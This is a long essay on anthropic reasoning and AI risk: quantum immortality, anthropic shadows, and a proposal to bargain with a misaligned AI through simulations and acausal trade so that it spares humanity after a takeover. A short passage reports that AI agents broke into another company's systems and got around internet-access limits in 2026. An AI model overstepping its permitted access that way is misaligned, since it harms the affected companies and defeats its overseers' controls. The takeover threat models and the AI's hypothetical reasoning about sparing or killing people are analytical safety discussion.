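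Suppose humanity will last a thousand centuries if alignment is easy and one century if it is hard, with the same number of people in every century. A pessimist who gives easy alignment a 10% chance could weight each possibility by how many centuries it lasts. The odds that alignment is easy would go from 1:9 to 1,000:9, and the pessimist would become 99% sure of it. But the pessimist also knows that this is the first century. Only one person in a thousand lives in the first century if alignment is easy, and everyone does if it is hard. Taking that into account brings the odds back to 1:9.

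Turchin accepts in the comments that this second step usually cancels the first. He hopes to avoid it with the "two-thirder" view of Sleeping Beauty, but on that view Beauty pays 67 cents for an even bet.

Turchin also applies the strong form outside AI, to theories of ageing. One theory holds that ageing is an evolved programme, in which case scientists may only need to find out how to turn it off. Another holds that ageing has many separate causes, which would make it extremely difficult to stop. On the strong form, people who are certain to live on should favour the first theory, because it gives them a better chance of living to see a cure. People should be suspicious of an argument that can settle a dispute in biology without any biological evidence. Turchin calls the general idea "transcendental advantage", meaning that all the unknown facts turn out in one's favour, and admits that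 it may sound absurd.

The weak form has an equivalent here too. A person who wants to live for a very long time may notice that they were born just as life-extension research was starting and that they have signed up to be frozen after death. Turchin admits that this may have a simpler explanation, which is that people who think about anthropic survival tend to live when such research is under way and to be the kind of people who sign up for freezing.

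### A genie and a bet on Taiwan

In the original comment on Miller and Turchin's post, the genie promises immortality to a trader on a prediction market, where people buy shares that pay out if some event happens. The commenter argued that if the promise is a reason to buy shares in a Taiwan war, then learning that quantum immortality is true should be an equally good reason, unless the market has already taken it into account. The commenter thought this argument needed no "weird anthropics math".

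Ordinary conditional probability is enough for the genie. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a war next year, and AI will arrive a few years later. Humanity's chance of surviving AI is 28% if a war has slowed things down and 8% if there was no war. Dividing the future into a thousand parts of equal measure gives these numbers.

| | All parts | Parts where people survive AI |
|---|---|---|
| War over Taiwan | 100 | 28 |
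| No war | 900 | 72 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |

The war happens in 10% of all parts but in 28% of those where people survive. A trader who trusts the genie's promise should therefore pay up to 28 cents for a share that pays a dollar if there is a war.

People who don't believe in immortality can sometimes use the 28% too. Miller and Turchin observe that a long-term investment benefits its owner only if humanity survives. Someone who is saving for old age and cares only about what they will be able to spend should plan for the worlds in which they reach old age, even if they think they will probably die first. A war over Taiwan has happened in 28% of those worlds, so they should avoid investments that such a war would ruin.

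A bet that pays out next year is different. A truthful genie would promise survival only in the 100 parts where people survive, but believers in quantum immortality in all 1,000 parts expect to survive. If they pay 28 cents for a share in every part, only 100 of the 1,000 shares pay a dollar, so they lose an average of 18 cents per share. They can't ignore the doomed parts on the grounds that nobody there will experience the loss, because the AI won't have killed anyone when the bet pays out. In 828 parts, doomed people will still be alive to see that there was no war and they lost.

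For the war to become more likely now, the survivors' later share of the measure would somehow have to affect what people see today. Miller and Turchin acknowledge that they haven't proved this, and that it isn't clear how measure would move back in time. Turchin suggests that future beings might run many simulations of the present, or that people should think of themselves as drawn from whole timelines, with more weight on the longer ones, rather than from moments within them. A commenter elsewhere on LessWrong likewise called survival "timeless", so that a person finds themselves on a long timeline from the start.

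In *Quantum Immortality and AI Risk* (2025), Turchin still holds that quantum immortality makes a person more likely to observe a world with easy alignment or an AI pause. But he also describes what he calls a straightforward application of immortality to AI, in which AI kills everyone except the observer. Someone who survived because the AI failed to kill them, or kept them as a hostage, would not have needed a war over Taiwan to survive, so even certain survival would be a weak reason to expect a war.

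### Guardian angels and fedoras

*Anthropically Blind*, a LessWrong post by Christopher King, makes a different argument against the original anthropic shadow, the idea that survivors learn nothing from surviving because they couldn't have observed anything else. King argues that people who reason this way would decide to stop if they could plan ahead.

He imagines a coin with "zero" on one side and "one" on the other. You think it equally likely that the coin always lands zero and that it is fair. If it ever lands one, you die. Before each toss you state a probability *p* that it will land one, and your friend Timmy receives

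1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²)

cookies, where *x* is the result. Timmy gets them even if you die.

Suppose the coin has landed zero seven times. Someone who thinks survival carries no information still gives the coin an even chance of being fair, and so puts the chance that the next toss isn't zero at 25%. But a fair coin would have killed you by now in 127 cases out of 128. The odds are therefore 128 to 1 that the coin always lands zero, and the right answer is 1/258, or about 0.4%. If you choose a policy before the first toss, you can see that answering 25% after seven zeros would lose Timmy about 30 cookies on average in that round alone.

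King generalises this by imagining that instead of dying you became a ghost that could only do nothing. If everything you valued were the same as before, the best policy would be the same too. A ghost never stops existing, so it has no reason to make special allowance for its own survival. One commenter objected that it matters what being a ghost feels like. King replied that, by his definition, you become a ghost only after all experience has ended.

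An immortalist might object that the coin game is unfair to them because the cookies still matter after they are dead. Turchin, commenting on King's post, found its main claim reasonable for most altruistic policies. King answers this sort of worry with an example from another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, in which survival is the only goal and the best policy still ignores the shadow.

King thinks that if strange coincidences kept saving us, they would be evidence for an "anthropic angel", his name for anything that protects people from death. An angel needn't be supernatural. A driver who has never crashed can infer that the car will probably protect them better than it protects its own bumper, because engineers designed it that way. Quantum immortality would be another angel. The more often an angel has saved you, the more you can rely on it, whereas under the original anthropic shadow,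 survivors should suspect that they have only been lucky. King wouldn't campaign to close the Large Hadron Collider if accidents kept stopping it whenever it was about to destroy the world.

In the comments on Miller and Turchin's post, King said quantum immortality was a separate hypothesis about the world, with a very low initial probability, and did not follow from many-worlds. He illustrated this with "Quantum Fedoralessness", a theory in which a quantum coin repeatedly gives you an even chance of receiving a fedora, but you experience only the branches in which you don't get one. If you have never owned a fedora, everything you have seen fits this theory. King thought its silliness should make people equally sceptical of quantum immortality.

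Turchin replied that many-worlds guarantees a survivor of any danger, so immortality requires little else, while nothing in physics connects immortality with hats. He also thought the comparison depended on the number of rounds. If 1,000 people each face ten rounds with even odds of death, about one will survive, and that person would be wrong to think they had special protection. Turchin said that after 30 rounds there would be only a 1% chance of any survivor, even if everyone on Earth took part, so a survivor would have evidence for many-worlds. His figure is wrong, because 30 rounds would leave about seven survivors out of eight billion people, and it takes about 40 rounds to bring the chance of any survivor below 1%.

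The point is reasonable once the number is corrected, but a survivor should suspect faulty equipment long before the fortieth round. Turchin also noted that a person who went through 30 rounds without getting a fedora would have evidence for many-worlds too. In both cases, the evidence comes from having lived through the rounds. Humanity hasn't yet lived through any attempt by a very capable AI to kill everyone, so Turchin's reply is no reason to expect helpful wars beforehand.

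### What could test the claim

King says no number of accidents or near misses would persuade him that the original shadow is real. He would change his mind if people who applied it to personal risks, such as driving, consistently made better decisions than people who didn't, and if nothing simpler explained their success. He expects them to do worse.

A participant in Embee's thread proposed looking for aliens. If alignment is hard and we survive anyway, most other civilisations that reached our level of technology were probably destroyed by their own AI. Finding their ruins would be good evidence that AI is dangerous and that we had been lucky. But people who never expected to survive would predict the same ruins, so finding them wouldn't show that anyone had been right to expect survival.

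Forecasting offers a more practical test. Forecasters could list many events that would slow AI down, along with similar events that wouldn't affect it, such as wars in places that make no chips, and estimate the chance of each in advance. If the weak form is true, events in the first group should happen more often than good forecasters expect, and those in the second about as often as they expect. Writing the list in advance matters because someone looking for signs tends to remember evidence that fits, such as a chip shortage, and forget evidence that doesn't, such as a year of record chip production.

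Even a surprising result might have an ordinary explanation. A commenter on *Anthropically Blind* considered what sort of accidents at the collider would be hard to explain in ordinary ways. If the same cleaning company keeps breaking things, the company is probably careless or malicious. It would be much stranger if unrelated accidents, such as birds dropping bits of baguette on the machinery, became more common as the collider's energy increased. For AI, the equivalent would be unrelated setbacks that became more frequent as the systems became more dangerous.

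The setbacks of 2026 don't fit that description. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It announced a broader pause in September, after another agent got around the limits on its internet access. People had noticed that the systems were becoming more dangerous, and the pauses were a response to that. AI's growth has also caused the shortage of memory chips, since data centres have been buying so many of them. The weak form predicts obstacles like these, but someone who expects to die with everyone else would have had just as much reason to predict them.

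## Survival through simulation or bargains with other worlds

A war or a chip shortage could save people by keeping dangerous AI from arriving. People might also survive after alignment fails and an AI takes control of the world, if the AI expects somebody to reward it for leaving them alive.

The most detailed case for surviving this way is *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024), a LessWrong post that drew 173 comments. Matolcsi traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted to an online discussion board in 2007, and to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which calls it "anthropic capture". In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) argues directly to future AIs, especially unfriendly ones, that exterminating humanity would not be in their interest.

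The idea is familiar enough that LessWrong users joke about it. A satirical post recommending luck as an AI safety strategy suggested coming as close as possible to solving alignment, so that AIs in branches where people narrowly failed could trade with AIs in branches where people succeeded.

### An offer to an AI that can't tell where it is

Matolcsi's argument has six premises.

1. Somewhere, a civilisation much like ours solves alignment and goes on to control a large part of the universe.
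2. Some of its members spend a little of that wealth on simulating societies that are about to build very capable AI.
3. A misaligned AI that has only just taken over can't tell whether its world is one of these simulations.
4. If it is, the simulators will give the AI ten real planets for sparing the people in it. An AI that harms them can expect a server to run on, at best.
5. If its world is real, sparing people costs the AI about one planet.
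6. The AI weighs the reward against the cost and acts on the result.

Suppose half of all civilisations like ours succeed, and each one that does runs two simulated takeovers. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that has just taken over should assign a two-thirds chance to being in a simulation. Suppose too that it wants as many paperclips as possible, and so values every planet equally. If it spares people, it gains 10 planets if it is in a simulation and loses one if it is not. On average, that is a gain of about 6.7 planets against a loss of a third of a planet. The deal is worth taking whenever the chance of being in such a simulation is above 1 in 11.

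To earn the reward, the AI must change its own code so that it will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and it must do this before it is clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. An AI in the real world will later become more confident that it is not in a simulation, because few simulators would build so many galaxies. By then it will be unable to break the deal.

Offering the AI a planet may not be enough to persuade it to spare people. The fastest way to start colonising space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, in which case sparing people would delay the AI. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's figures, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, because distant galaxies are continually moving out of reach. If rival aliens are also expanding, the loss could be as much as one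 part in a hundred million. Matolcsi proposes that the survivors offer more than the AI expects to lose, and thinks enough people would contribute to raise one part in ten million.

This is really an exchange rather than a trick, despite the post's title. People in luckier worlds give up planets so that people in unluckier ones can live. Philosophers call this acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict that the other will do the same.

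### Why the number of simulations may not matter

In 2022, Nate Soares, writing as So8res, argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* against the belief that AIs which understand acausal reasoning would be friendly. One example of this belief was a suggestion on Twitter that a paperclip maximiser might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons.

Matolcsi accepts most of what Soares wrote: people today can't build a simulation that would fool such an AI, they can't ask it for half the universe while offering less than half in return, and they can't compensate it with resources it gave them. But under the new proposal, people would ask for one planet, and worlds where people solved alignment without the AI's help would compensate it.

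In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares replied that running many simulations achieves nothing, because an AI whose goal is to make paperclips in the real world will judge each policy by how many planets it yields in total. A million simulations that offer ten planets each are worth as much to the AI as one that offers ten million.

Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations in which sparing people brought no reward, so a young AI would have less reason to think that its simulators were friendly. If AIs win in 999 worlds out of 1,000, they have about a thousand times as many resources for simulations as the human survivors do. Bushnaq concluded that simulations can't improve on ordinary bargaining, in which a side with a one in a thousand chance of winning gets roughly a thousandth of the resources.

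This is a good objection to the simulations, but it leaves much of the bargain intact. A thousandth of the universe would be far more than people need. Ryan Greenblatt, who argued on Matolcsi's side for much of the discussion, thought a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to stop it killing everyone. Matolcsi agreed that the number of simulations shouldn't matter to an ideal reasoner, but wanted many anyway in case the first AI to take over doesn't reason ideally. An AI that isn't persuaded by acausal trade might still worry that it is being watched in a simulation.

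### Seventy-five coin tosses

If the survivors are to pay, there have to be enough of them. Soares doubted this, and put the problem in terms of quantum coin tosses. Suppose that humanity, from where it stands now, would need 75 of them all to go its way. The surviving branches would then have a measure of

2⁻⁷⁵ ≈ 1 / 38,000,000,000,000,000,000,000

of the total. Even if the survivors handed over everything they owned, an AI that values all matter equally would have to spread that gain over all the branches in which it had won. By Soares's reckoning, the survivors would struggle to buy the losers a single star.

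The arithmetic is simple. Let *m* be the measure of the branches where people succeed, and *c* the share of its universe that an AI gives up by sparing people. The survivors must then pay a share *f* of their own universe, where

f = c × (1 − m) / m

The table takes *c* to be one part in a hundred million, the upper figure for a year's delay.

| Measure of the branches where people succeed | What the survivors must pay |
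|---|---|
| 10% | One part in 11 million of their universe |
| 1 in 1,000 | One part in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | Ten times everything they have |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | About 380 trillion times everything they have |

On these figures, Matolcsi's one part in ten million is enough only if people succeed in at least 9% of the measure. The survivors could offer much more than one part in ten million, but the deal becomes impossible once their share of the measure falls to somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion. Matolcsi conceded that at one in a billion it would be hard to offer enough for a year's delay.

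Soares chose the exponent 75 because it is roughly where the survivors' resources run out, and said he had not tried to estimate the real figure. He suspected that facts shared by every branch have already largely settled whether humanity survives. If those facts are bad, he guessed, the surviving branches make up a much smaller share than 2⁻⁷⁵.

When the branches separated also matters. People who can already hear the AI's self-replicating factories coming have almost no surviving versions that split off in the last few minutes. Starting from fifty years ago, 75 coin tosses could change who was born, and Soares thought they very likely could save us. He guessed that saving a doomed Earth starting from 2024 would take more than 75, but he hadn't thought about it much and expected that arguments could change his mind.

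Matolcsi answered that nobody who believed this should work on AI safety. Quantum events affect who is born, including alignment researchers. If all the quantum events of the last fifty years together can't change humanity's chances by more than 2⁻⁷⁵, then no single researcher's career can either, and Soares would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

Greenblatt estimated the effect by supposing that Soares is 35 and that his existence lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one in ten billion. A small quantum change 35 years ago could have decided whether somebody like him was born, so one such change could shift the risk by at least one in ten billion, vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Even a change ten years ago that spared him a week's illness would lower the risk by about one in ten trillion.

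These figures are averages over everything we don't know about alignment, as Greenblatt partly acknowledged. Soares could reply that his work matters in worlds where the outcome is close, and that where alignment is far out of reach, neither he nor a lucky week makes any noticeable difference. That seems right. It implies that people who think alignment depends on luck can expect plenty of other branches to have the resources to help, while pessimists who think it is simply too hard, and so need the help more, can expect almost none.

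### Help from distant relatives and aliens

Matolcsi saw no reason the help had to come from branches that split off recently. It could come from a human history that diverged from ours 200 years ago, or from any civilisation similar enough to ours that somebody in it would think of the same plan.

This makes success more likely somewhere, but the rescuers would be strangers to us. Soares thought they would have many doomed worlds to care about besides ours, and no easy way to tell which of them had existed. He compared this to a box of gas that started out squeezed into one corner. Once the gas has spread out, anyone can draw a plausible arrangement of its molecules, but in almost none of those arrangements would the gas return to the corner if its motion were reversed. Similarly, rescuers might spend their resources bargaining with AIs that no real history had produced.

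Soares later withdrew this objection. Matolcsi had proposed a bet on it, and while they were settling the terms, Soares came to agree that the simulators wouldn't need to reproduce our history exactly. Their simulations would be real events in a branch of substantial measure. They could even wait for real aliens nearby to build a misaligned AI, and make that AI the offer. An AI like ours would then have to consider that it might be the one being observed. Another commenter still doubted that anyone could fool a superintelligence about where it was. Soares agreed that this would be hard, but thought this wouldn't matter because the simulators could use real aliens.

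Greenblatt placed more hope in aliens than in other humans, because more competent species might save us even if people like us always fail. He guessed that evolved creatures, as opposed to misaligned AIs, control about half of all resources, and thought that even a thousandth might be enough. The aliens' motive could be insurance. A species that doesn't yet know whether it will solve alignment would like others to save it if it fails, so it commits to saving others if it succeeds.

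Soares thought the premiums would be high, because failures are likely to be correlated. Competent species can also work out that they are competent, which gives them less reason to stay in the pool. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour who wants to join other people's cancer insurance. He added that if aliens do save us, we will deserve about as much credit as a child who watches a firefighter rescue someone and says they would have done the same.

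### Being spared and being copied

Soares expects something much less comforting from aliens. The AI might kill everyone but store copies of their minds, in case it later meets aliens who will pay for them. Some might buy the copies out of kindness and give them a pleasant life. Others would buy them for reasons alien to us. He suggested that people who insist nobody can experience death should expect to experience this sort of thing. He still thought "the AI kills us all" was a fair description of it.

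Matolcsi's price list treats these outcomes differently:

- Leaving humanity alive and free on Earth earns the full ten planets, less a deduction for everyone killed during the takeover.
- Permanently leaving some smaller human population alive and free earns two.
- Killing everyone but running their minds on a computer also earns two, provided that the copies have experiences like those of the originals.

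An AI that kept a few people as hostages would presumably earn nothing, since the payment is for leaving them free.

Whether a stored copy's life counts as the dead person's survival depends on one's view of identity. The copy has a better claim than a chance duplicate in a distant part of a large universe, because it comes from the person's own brain. A rescued version of the person from another branch has a weaker claim than the copy does. Soares imagined telling people that they won't really die, because somebody with the same genes and childhood, whose path split from theirs many years ago, will wake up in a simulation and learn that aliens have saved them. He granted that this was easier to argue for than a rescue of the people actually here, but putting it that way didn't feel honest to him.

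We might also be living in one of the simulations. Matolcsi thinks the reasons that should persuade the AI should persuade us too, and that friendly simulators might then rescue us whatever the AI did. But he would prefer to fill his own simulations with people who only appear to be conscious, or with actors from outside, so that nobody suffers. Anyone who knows they are conscious therefore has some evidence that they aren't in that kind of simulation. If conscious people were necessary, he would want to give them an afterlife good enough that they were glad to have existed.

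### Whether both sides would keep the bargain

The survivors must still want to keep the bargain after the danger has passed. Wei Dai doubted that anyone alive now could bind them, just as a child's vow to spend all their future wealth on comic books and action figures won't bind the adult. Matolcsi thought an adult probably would honour a solemn childhood promise to spend one part in a hundred million that way. Dai replied that such a share might matter much more to people who can always turn more resources into more of what they value. Soares suspected the survivors would prefer a bigger universe of their own. However, keeping the bargain doesn't require everyone's support, and another commenter noted that an AI that saw an even chance of the promise being kept would still take the deal.

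How the AI would respond is harder to predict. It has to take seriously a reward from beings it has never seen, which some very shrewd people would never do. Matolcsi guesses that a mind so dismissive of abstract arguments wouldn't manage to take over the world, but admits that people with exactly this attitude do well in politics. Training also may not produce an AI that reasons acausally. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that such reasoning can be the best policy by its own standard without helping the agents who use it to gain resources, so selection won't necessarily favour those agents.

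The AI may also want something that the survivors refuse to provide. If it would use its ten planets for cruelty, the survivors would have to find a substitute that it valued as much, and there might not be one. Or it might think of so many possible simulators, all wanting different things, that it ignored them all.

### Expecting alignment to fail and people to live

If the bargain works, there is no contradiction in thinking that alignment will probably fail and that people will probably live. Leaving aside other ways of surviving,

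P(people survive) = P(alignment succeeds) + P(alignment fails) × P(the AI spares people, given that it fails)

If alignment has a 10% chance of succeeding and a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of sparing people, humanity's chance of survival is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. For that chance to reach 95%, a misaligned AI would have to spare people about 94% of the time. That is a high probability to place on an argument with several premises, especially when Soares, Bushnaq and Dai each dispute a different one.

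The bargain doesn't depend on quantum immortality. Only the AI has to reason anthropically, when it considers which world it is in. But an estimate of P(doom) should already account for the bargain, like any other way of surviving, so Matolcsi presents the argument as a strong case against putting the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80%.

Even if humanity survived this way, any particular person might still die. An AI racing to take over before its rivals might use weapons of mass destruction, and losing part of a ten-planet reward wouldn't deter it if it stood to gain the universe. Matolcsi thinks it might well bomb the United States but would have no reason to bomb Papua New Guinea.

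## What survivors would live through and what to do now

An AI that leaves people free in return for a reward has a reason to treat them well. Quantum immortality gives no such assurance, because it promises only that somebody will be left to observe something. In October 2025 Turchin posted a list of six ways in which one person might outlive an AI catastrophe:

- The AI halts or fails to kill them, and they live on in the ruins, perhaps with a few others.
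- The AI keeps them as a hostage, for experiments or for a future bargain with aliens.
- The AI's misaligned goals lead it to keep them and many other people alive in torment. This is an s-risk, a risk of suffering on a very large scale.
- Something unexpected saves them. Aliens arrive, or they wake from a simulation or a bad dream, or a friendly AI in a distant part of the universe resurrects them.
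- They become part of the AI, for example as an uploaded mind.
- They were already living in a simulation that a hostile AI runs. The AI fails to switch it off completely, so they carry on in a half-working version or in another copy.

Some of these might be pleasant. Turchin thinks even a hostage could have a good life if the AI didn't torture them. But all six begin with a person watching a disaster in which many others die.

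### How much company a survivor would have

The larger the group of survivors, the more likely any particular person is to belong to it. Suppose one of two equally likely catastrophes happens. The first kills 99% of people and the second kills 1%. A given person has a 1% chance of surviving the first and a 99% chance of surviving the second. So if they survive, they should be 99% sure that the milder one happened.

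Turchin guesses on these grounds that the observer would see about half of humanity survive. The figure depends on how likely severe catastrophes are beforehand. If every survival rate from 0% to 100% were equally likely beforehand, a survivor should expect two thirds of humanity to survive. An estimate of one half requires heavy losses to be more likely than light ones.

This makes it strange to expect to be the lone survivor. Suppose that 99 AI catastrophes in 100 leave one person in a million alive, and the other leaves half. About 99.98% of the measure in which a given person survives is then in the catastrophe that leaves half alive. However, this calculation pools the survivors of both kinds of catastrophe. If the severity is a fixed fact, immortalists who follow each path separately think they are certain to survive either kind, so they should be 99% sure of ending up almost alone.

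Turchin also expects a large group of survivors to shrink quickly in a world full of killer drones. If immortality holds, the observer would be among the last of them, though probably badly injured. He ties this prediction to path-based identity, under which a person heading into a catastrophe can continue only by surviving it. State-based identity counts any mind that thinks it is this person as the same person. It points to happier worlds, because most such minds live where AI was never a danger.

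In *What are the surviving worlds like?*, KvmanThinking (2025) asked LessWrong users to describe life in the branches that still contain people. They asked whether everyone had abandoned the arms race and gone back to something like normality, a lucky researcher had found an alignment method that worked, or something much worse had happened.

One of the two answers to the question was that a nuclear war or a biological weapon had set technology back without killing everyone. Training AI needs supercomputers and the industry that supports them, so the survivors had time to come up with something better. They might have learned to cooperate (the answer adds "hahaha" here) or turned to genetic enhancement, which needs less infrastructure.

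The other answer was a proposal to build a superintelligence that is a place rather than an agent. People would sit in armchairs with brain-computer interfaces and enter a digital copy of the Earth, where somebody hit by a bus would open their eyes at home. Humans would be the only agents in it. This is a plan for avoiding misaligned agents, so it gives little indication of what people would find if they survived by luck.

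The war is a more natural guess, but it could kill the people who hope to survive. If a war that kills half of humanity and a treaty that kills nobody are equally likely to delay AI, a given person is twice as likely to be alive after the treaty. Another LessWrong commenter expected nearly all surviving branches to look fairly ordinary. In most of them, the commenter thought, slightly luckier versions of the same people would have solved alignment through hard work. The commenter concluded that even someone who plans only for those branches has the same work to do now.

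### Survival without end

A person who always survives has to survive old age too. According to a University of Manchester account, Lewis's argument implies that we should expect to live forever, whatever happens to us. Far more would have to go right for a person to remain healthy than to remain barely alive, so Lewis feared an endless life of injury, illness and loneliness.

*Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) replies that the real problem is deciding which future individual is the same person. It combines Lewis's own view, that a person consists of stages spread out in time, with the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory that I am whichever later person most closely continues me, my "closest continuer". This could help if a healthier successor had a better claim to be me than a badly damaged one. But when every healthy version has died, the damaged one may be the closest continuer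 left.

Turchin, drawing on Paul Almond, replies that extreme misery should not last for millennia. Suppose a hunted survivor has a one in ten chance of lasting each further year, and a one in a billion chance of being rescued by aliens. After ten years, the chance of having lasted unaided is one in ten billion, so someone still alive is ten times as likely to have been rescued by aliens as to have lasted unaided. The longer ordinary survival stays this unlikely, the more likely it is that anyone still alive survived in some strange way.

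The argument makes it less likely that a dying person will linger indefinitely in the same condition, but the strange alternatives could still be bad. Being kept alive as an AI's prisoner is also an unlikely way to last a thousand years, but it may be far more likely than being rescued by aliens. Someone suggested to Turchin that random quantum fluctuations could keep a brain going even after the universe has run down. He answered that a state-based immortal could continue as a similar mind in a younger universe, while a path-based one would have to create a new universe and jump into it.

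### Two ways of valuing branches

Whether the prospect of terrible survival should change what a person does depends on how they value branches in which they are dead. In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, Papineau compares two rules for judging a choice. Under the first, people consider the good and bad results it is likely to bring to their successors, meaning the future people who continue their lives. Under the second, they consider how likely it is to produce good or bad outcomes, whether or not they have a successor to experience them. The rules give the same answer for ordinary bets but different answers when one of the outcomes is the person's own death, because the first rule leaves that outcome out.

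Papineau considers the suggestion that only experiences have value, so an outcome without any can be ignored. He gives the example of someone who wants their secret garden to flourish after they die, even if nobody will ever enjoy it, which is an unusual wish but makes sense. He also points out that choosing involves comparing outcomes, so even if an outcome without experiences has zero value, it is worse than one that a person's future experiences make valuable. Like Wallace, he adds that the same reasoning would apply in a single world, and like Carroll, he takes into account the branches where a person dies.

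Papineau's objections would not apply to a version of many-worlds in which a branch exists only if some mind experiences it. In that version, no branch would contain a dead person without also containing an observer. He notes that most versions of many-worlds don't include this condition. If one did, it would imply that there is no danger in actions that would probably destroy all conscious life.

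The choice of rule matters a great deal for AI. Suppose two agents agree that there is a 10% chance of surviving well, a 1% chance of surviving in terrible conditions, and an 89% chance that everyone dies. An agent who weighs every branch by its measure puts good survival at 10%, while one who counts only the branches in which they live puts it at 10 out of 11, or about 91%.

Suppose a change in AI development moves one percentage point from death to terrible survival. For the second agent, the good share falls to 10 out of 12, or 83%.

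If good survival scores +100, death 0 and terrible survival −100, the average falls from 9 to 8 for the agent who counts every outcome. For the agent who counts only survivors, it falls from 82 to 67, a loss about fifteen times as large. The table shows some other changes from the same starting point.

| Situation | Good survival | Terrible survival | Death | Average score over all branches | Good share where the agent lives |
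|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 1% | 89% | 9 | 91% |
| One point moves from death to terrible survival | 10% | 2% | 88% | 8 | 83% |
| Both kinds of survival become twice as likely | 20% | 2% | 78% | 18 | 91% |
| Ten points move from death to survival, eight good and two terrible | 18% | 3% | 79% | 15 | 86% |
| Nearly everything becomes death | 1% | 0% | 99% | 1 | 100% |

The second agent gains nothing from doubling humanity's chance of survival if the ratio of good to terrible survival stays the same, so they have no reason to prevent deaths as such. They should even turn down a rescue with an 80% chance of going well, because the chance would have to be above 10 in 11 (about 91%) to improve their prospects. They would also choose the bottom row over all the others, although good survival is only a tenth as likely there as at the start.

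A person who values branches like this should fear s-risk far more than extinction. They would worry about attempts to persuade a misaligned AI to keep people alive, because that might replace death with captivity. They would still care about other people's deaths in branches where they survive, so they should prefer a catastrophe that kills them and their whole family to one that kills the family and spares them.

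People who weigh every branch can also decide that s-risk matters most. If terrible survival were a thousand times as bad as good survival is good, a one percent chance of it would outweigh everything else in the table. But they decide this because of how bad they think the suffering is, and they still have reasons to prevent death.

Most people probably have some values of each kind. The commenter who expected surviving branches to look ordinary suggested that some human desires are mainly for experiences, while others, such as a mother's love, are about what happens in the world. A parent who wants their child to grow up safely is not comforted by the thought of never experiencing the child's death. Anthropic reasoning could therefore reassure people about only some of the things they care about.

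Yudkowsky, who accepts many-worlds, says people should almost always make the same decision whether something has a 90% probability or happens in nine worlds out of ten. Because feelings don't shrink in proportion to small numbers, he also suggests that anyone tempted to dwell on a world with less than a one-in-a-trillion share of the future first roll a ten-sided die until they get twelve nines in a row. They may then think about that world for one minute before they have to start rolling again.

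### A fact to discover or a preference to examine

If the two agents agree about every branch and differ only in what they value, it is unclear what would make quantum immortality true or false. Vladimir Nesov made this point in the comments on Miller and Turchin's post. He thought the only relevant factual question was whether many-worlds is correct, and that large quantum computers might provide evidence about it. Once we know the branches exist, there is "no further fact" about immortality to find. A person has several versions in different branches, much as there could be several copies in one world, and a decision theory should tell the person how to weigh what happens to each.

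Turchin answered that immortality means a person will always observe a next moment of experience, which is a stronger claim than that similar minds exist. Some people accept that a copy of them will live on somewhere, but insist that it will not be them and that their own death will be permanent. They agree with Turchin about the facts but disagree about the first-person perspective.

The example seems to support Nesov's view at least as much. Two people who agree about everything that happens but disagree about whether to expect survival can't settle their argument by observation, because any survivor will find themselves alive whichever of them is right. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* discusses Derek Parfit's account of identity, which holds that there are no facts about who somebody is beyond the physical and psychological ones. If that is correct, the two can disagree only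 about how much each future person matters.

Nesov compared the first-person perspective to the taste of cheese, which is real but doesn't help anyone design a computer chip. He thought that saying you can ignore your falling measure because some version of you survives was like saying you can ignore reality because a number can represent you and all numbers exist.

Turchin also objected to Nesov that a decision theory designed to rule out immortality can't count as evidence against it. But people who accept many-worlds already weigh outcomes by measure in every other quantum bet, so nobody needs to invent that rule for this purpose.

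Both eventually came back to values. Turchin said that people strongly want not to die, and that he wants some of his copies to survive even if this serves no other goal. He thought the crux was whether an agent should treat a loss of measure as a partial death. Nesov replied that a decision theory should work for any set of values and let people correct their own, since everyone's present idea of what they want is wrong in some detail. He classed quantum immortality as a moral theory because it builds in a particular view of what matters.

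Turchin then suggested that immortality works only in evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to choose whatever action would be the best news. He still distinguished predicting that a person will survive from recommending that anyone gamble on it, and thought the prediction depended less on decision theory. This lets him hold the belief without acting recklessly. But believers become harder to tell from non-believers the more carefully they avoid acting on the belief.

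### Agents who disappear

Other people could take advantage of someone who acts on this belief. A commenter on the same post imagined an agent who expects to experience only the favourable result of a gamble in which a quantum event might kill them in their sleep. The agent would therefore take such a gamble for any reward, however small. Others would keep offering these gambles, since the agent also doesn't care what happens to their belongings in the worlds where they die.

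After twenty gambles with even odds of survival, the agent is alive in about a millionth of the original measure. The commenter concluded that such agents should almost never meet each other or the rest of us. Turchin agreed that taking these gambles would be a bad policy to recommend, because anyone who followed it would soon end up in an empty world.

One of his two qualifications was that a person's measure falls very quickly anyway, because the world is always branching. This seems to confuse dividing measure with losing it. When someone lives on in both of two branches, each version has less measure than the original, but the total stays the same. The total falls if they die in one of the branches.

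Almond added the other qualification, suggesting that a whole civilisation might take such gambles together. Everyone would live or die at once, so no survivor would end up in an empty world. This could explain why we see no aliens. A civilisation that built dangerous AI without worrying, on the grounds that nobody would be left to regret it, would be taking the same kind of gamble. To people in a surviving branch, the policy would appear to have worked perfectly, even though nearly everyone who adopted it across all branches would be dead.

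### Investments and reputations

As in the Taiwan example, someone saving only for their own old age can ignore the worlds where they die before reaching it. Miller and Turchin also use investments to show why it would then matter what is likely to keep that person alive.

They suppose that if the pessimists are right, AI will soon become very powerful. If the pessimists are wrong, it will probably be because AI reached human level in only some of the vital areas. Shares in a company that has invested heavily in AI, such as Microsoft, should therefore do best if the danger was real and humanity got lucky.

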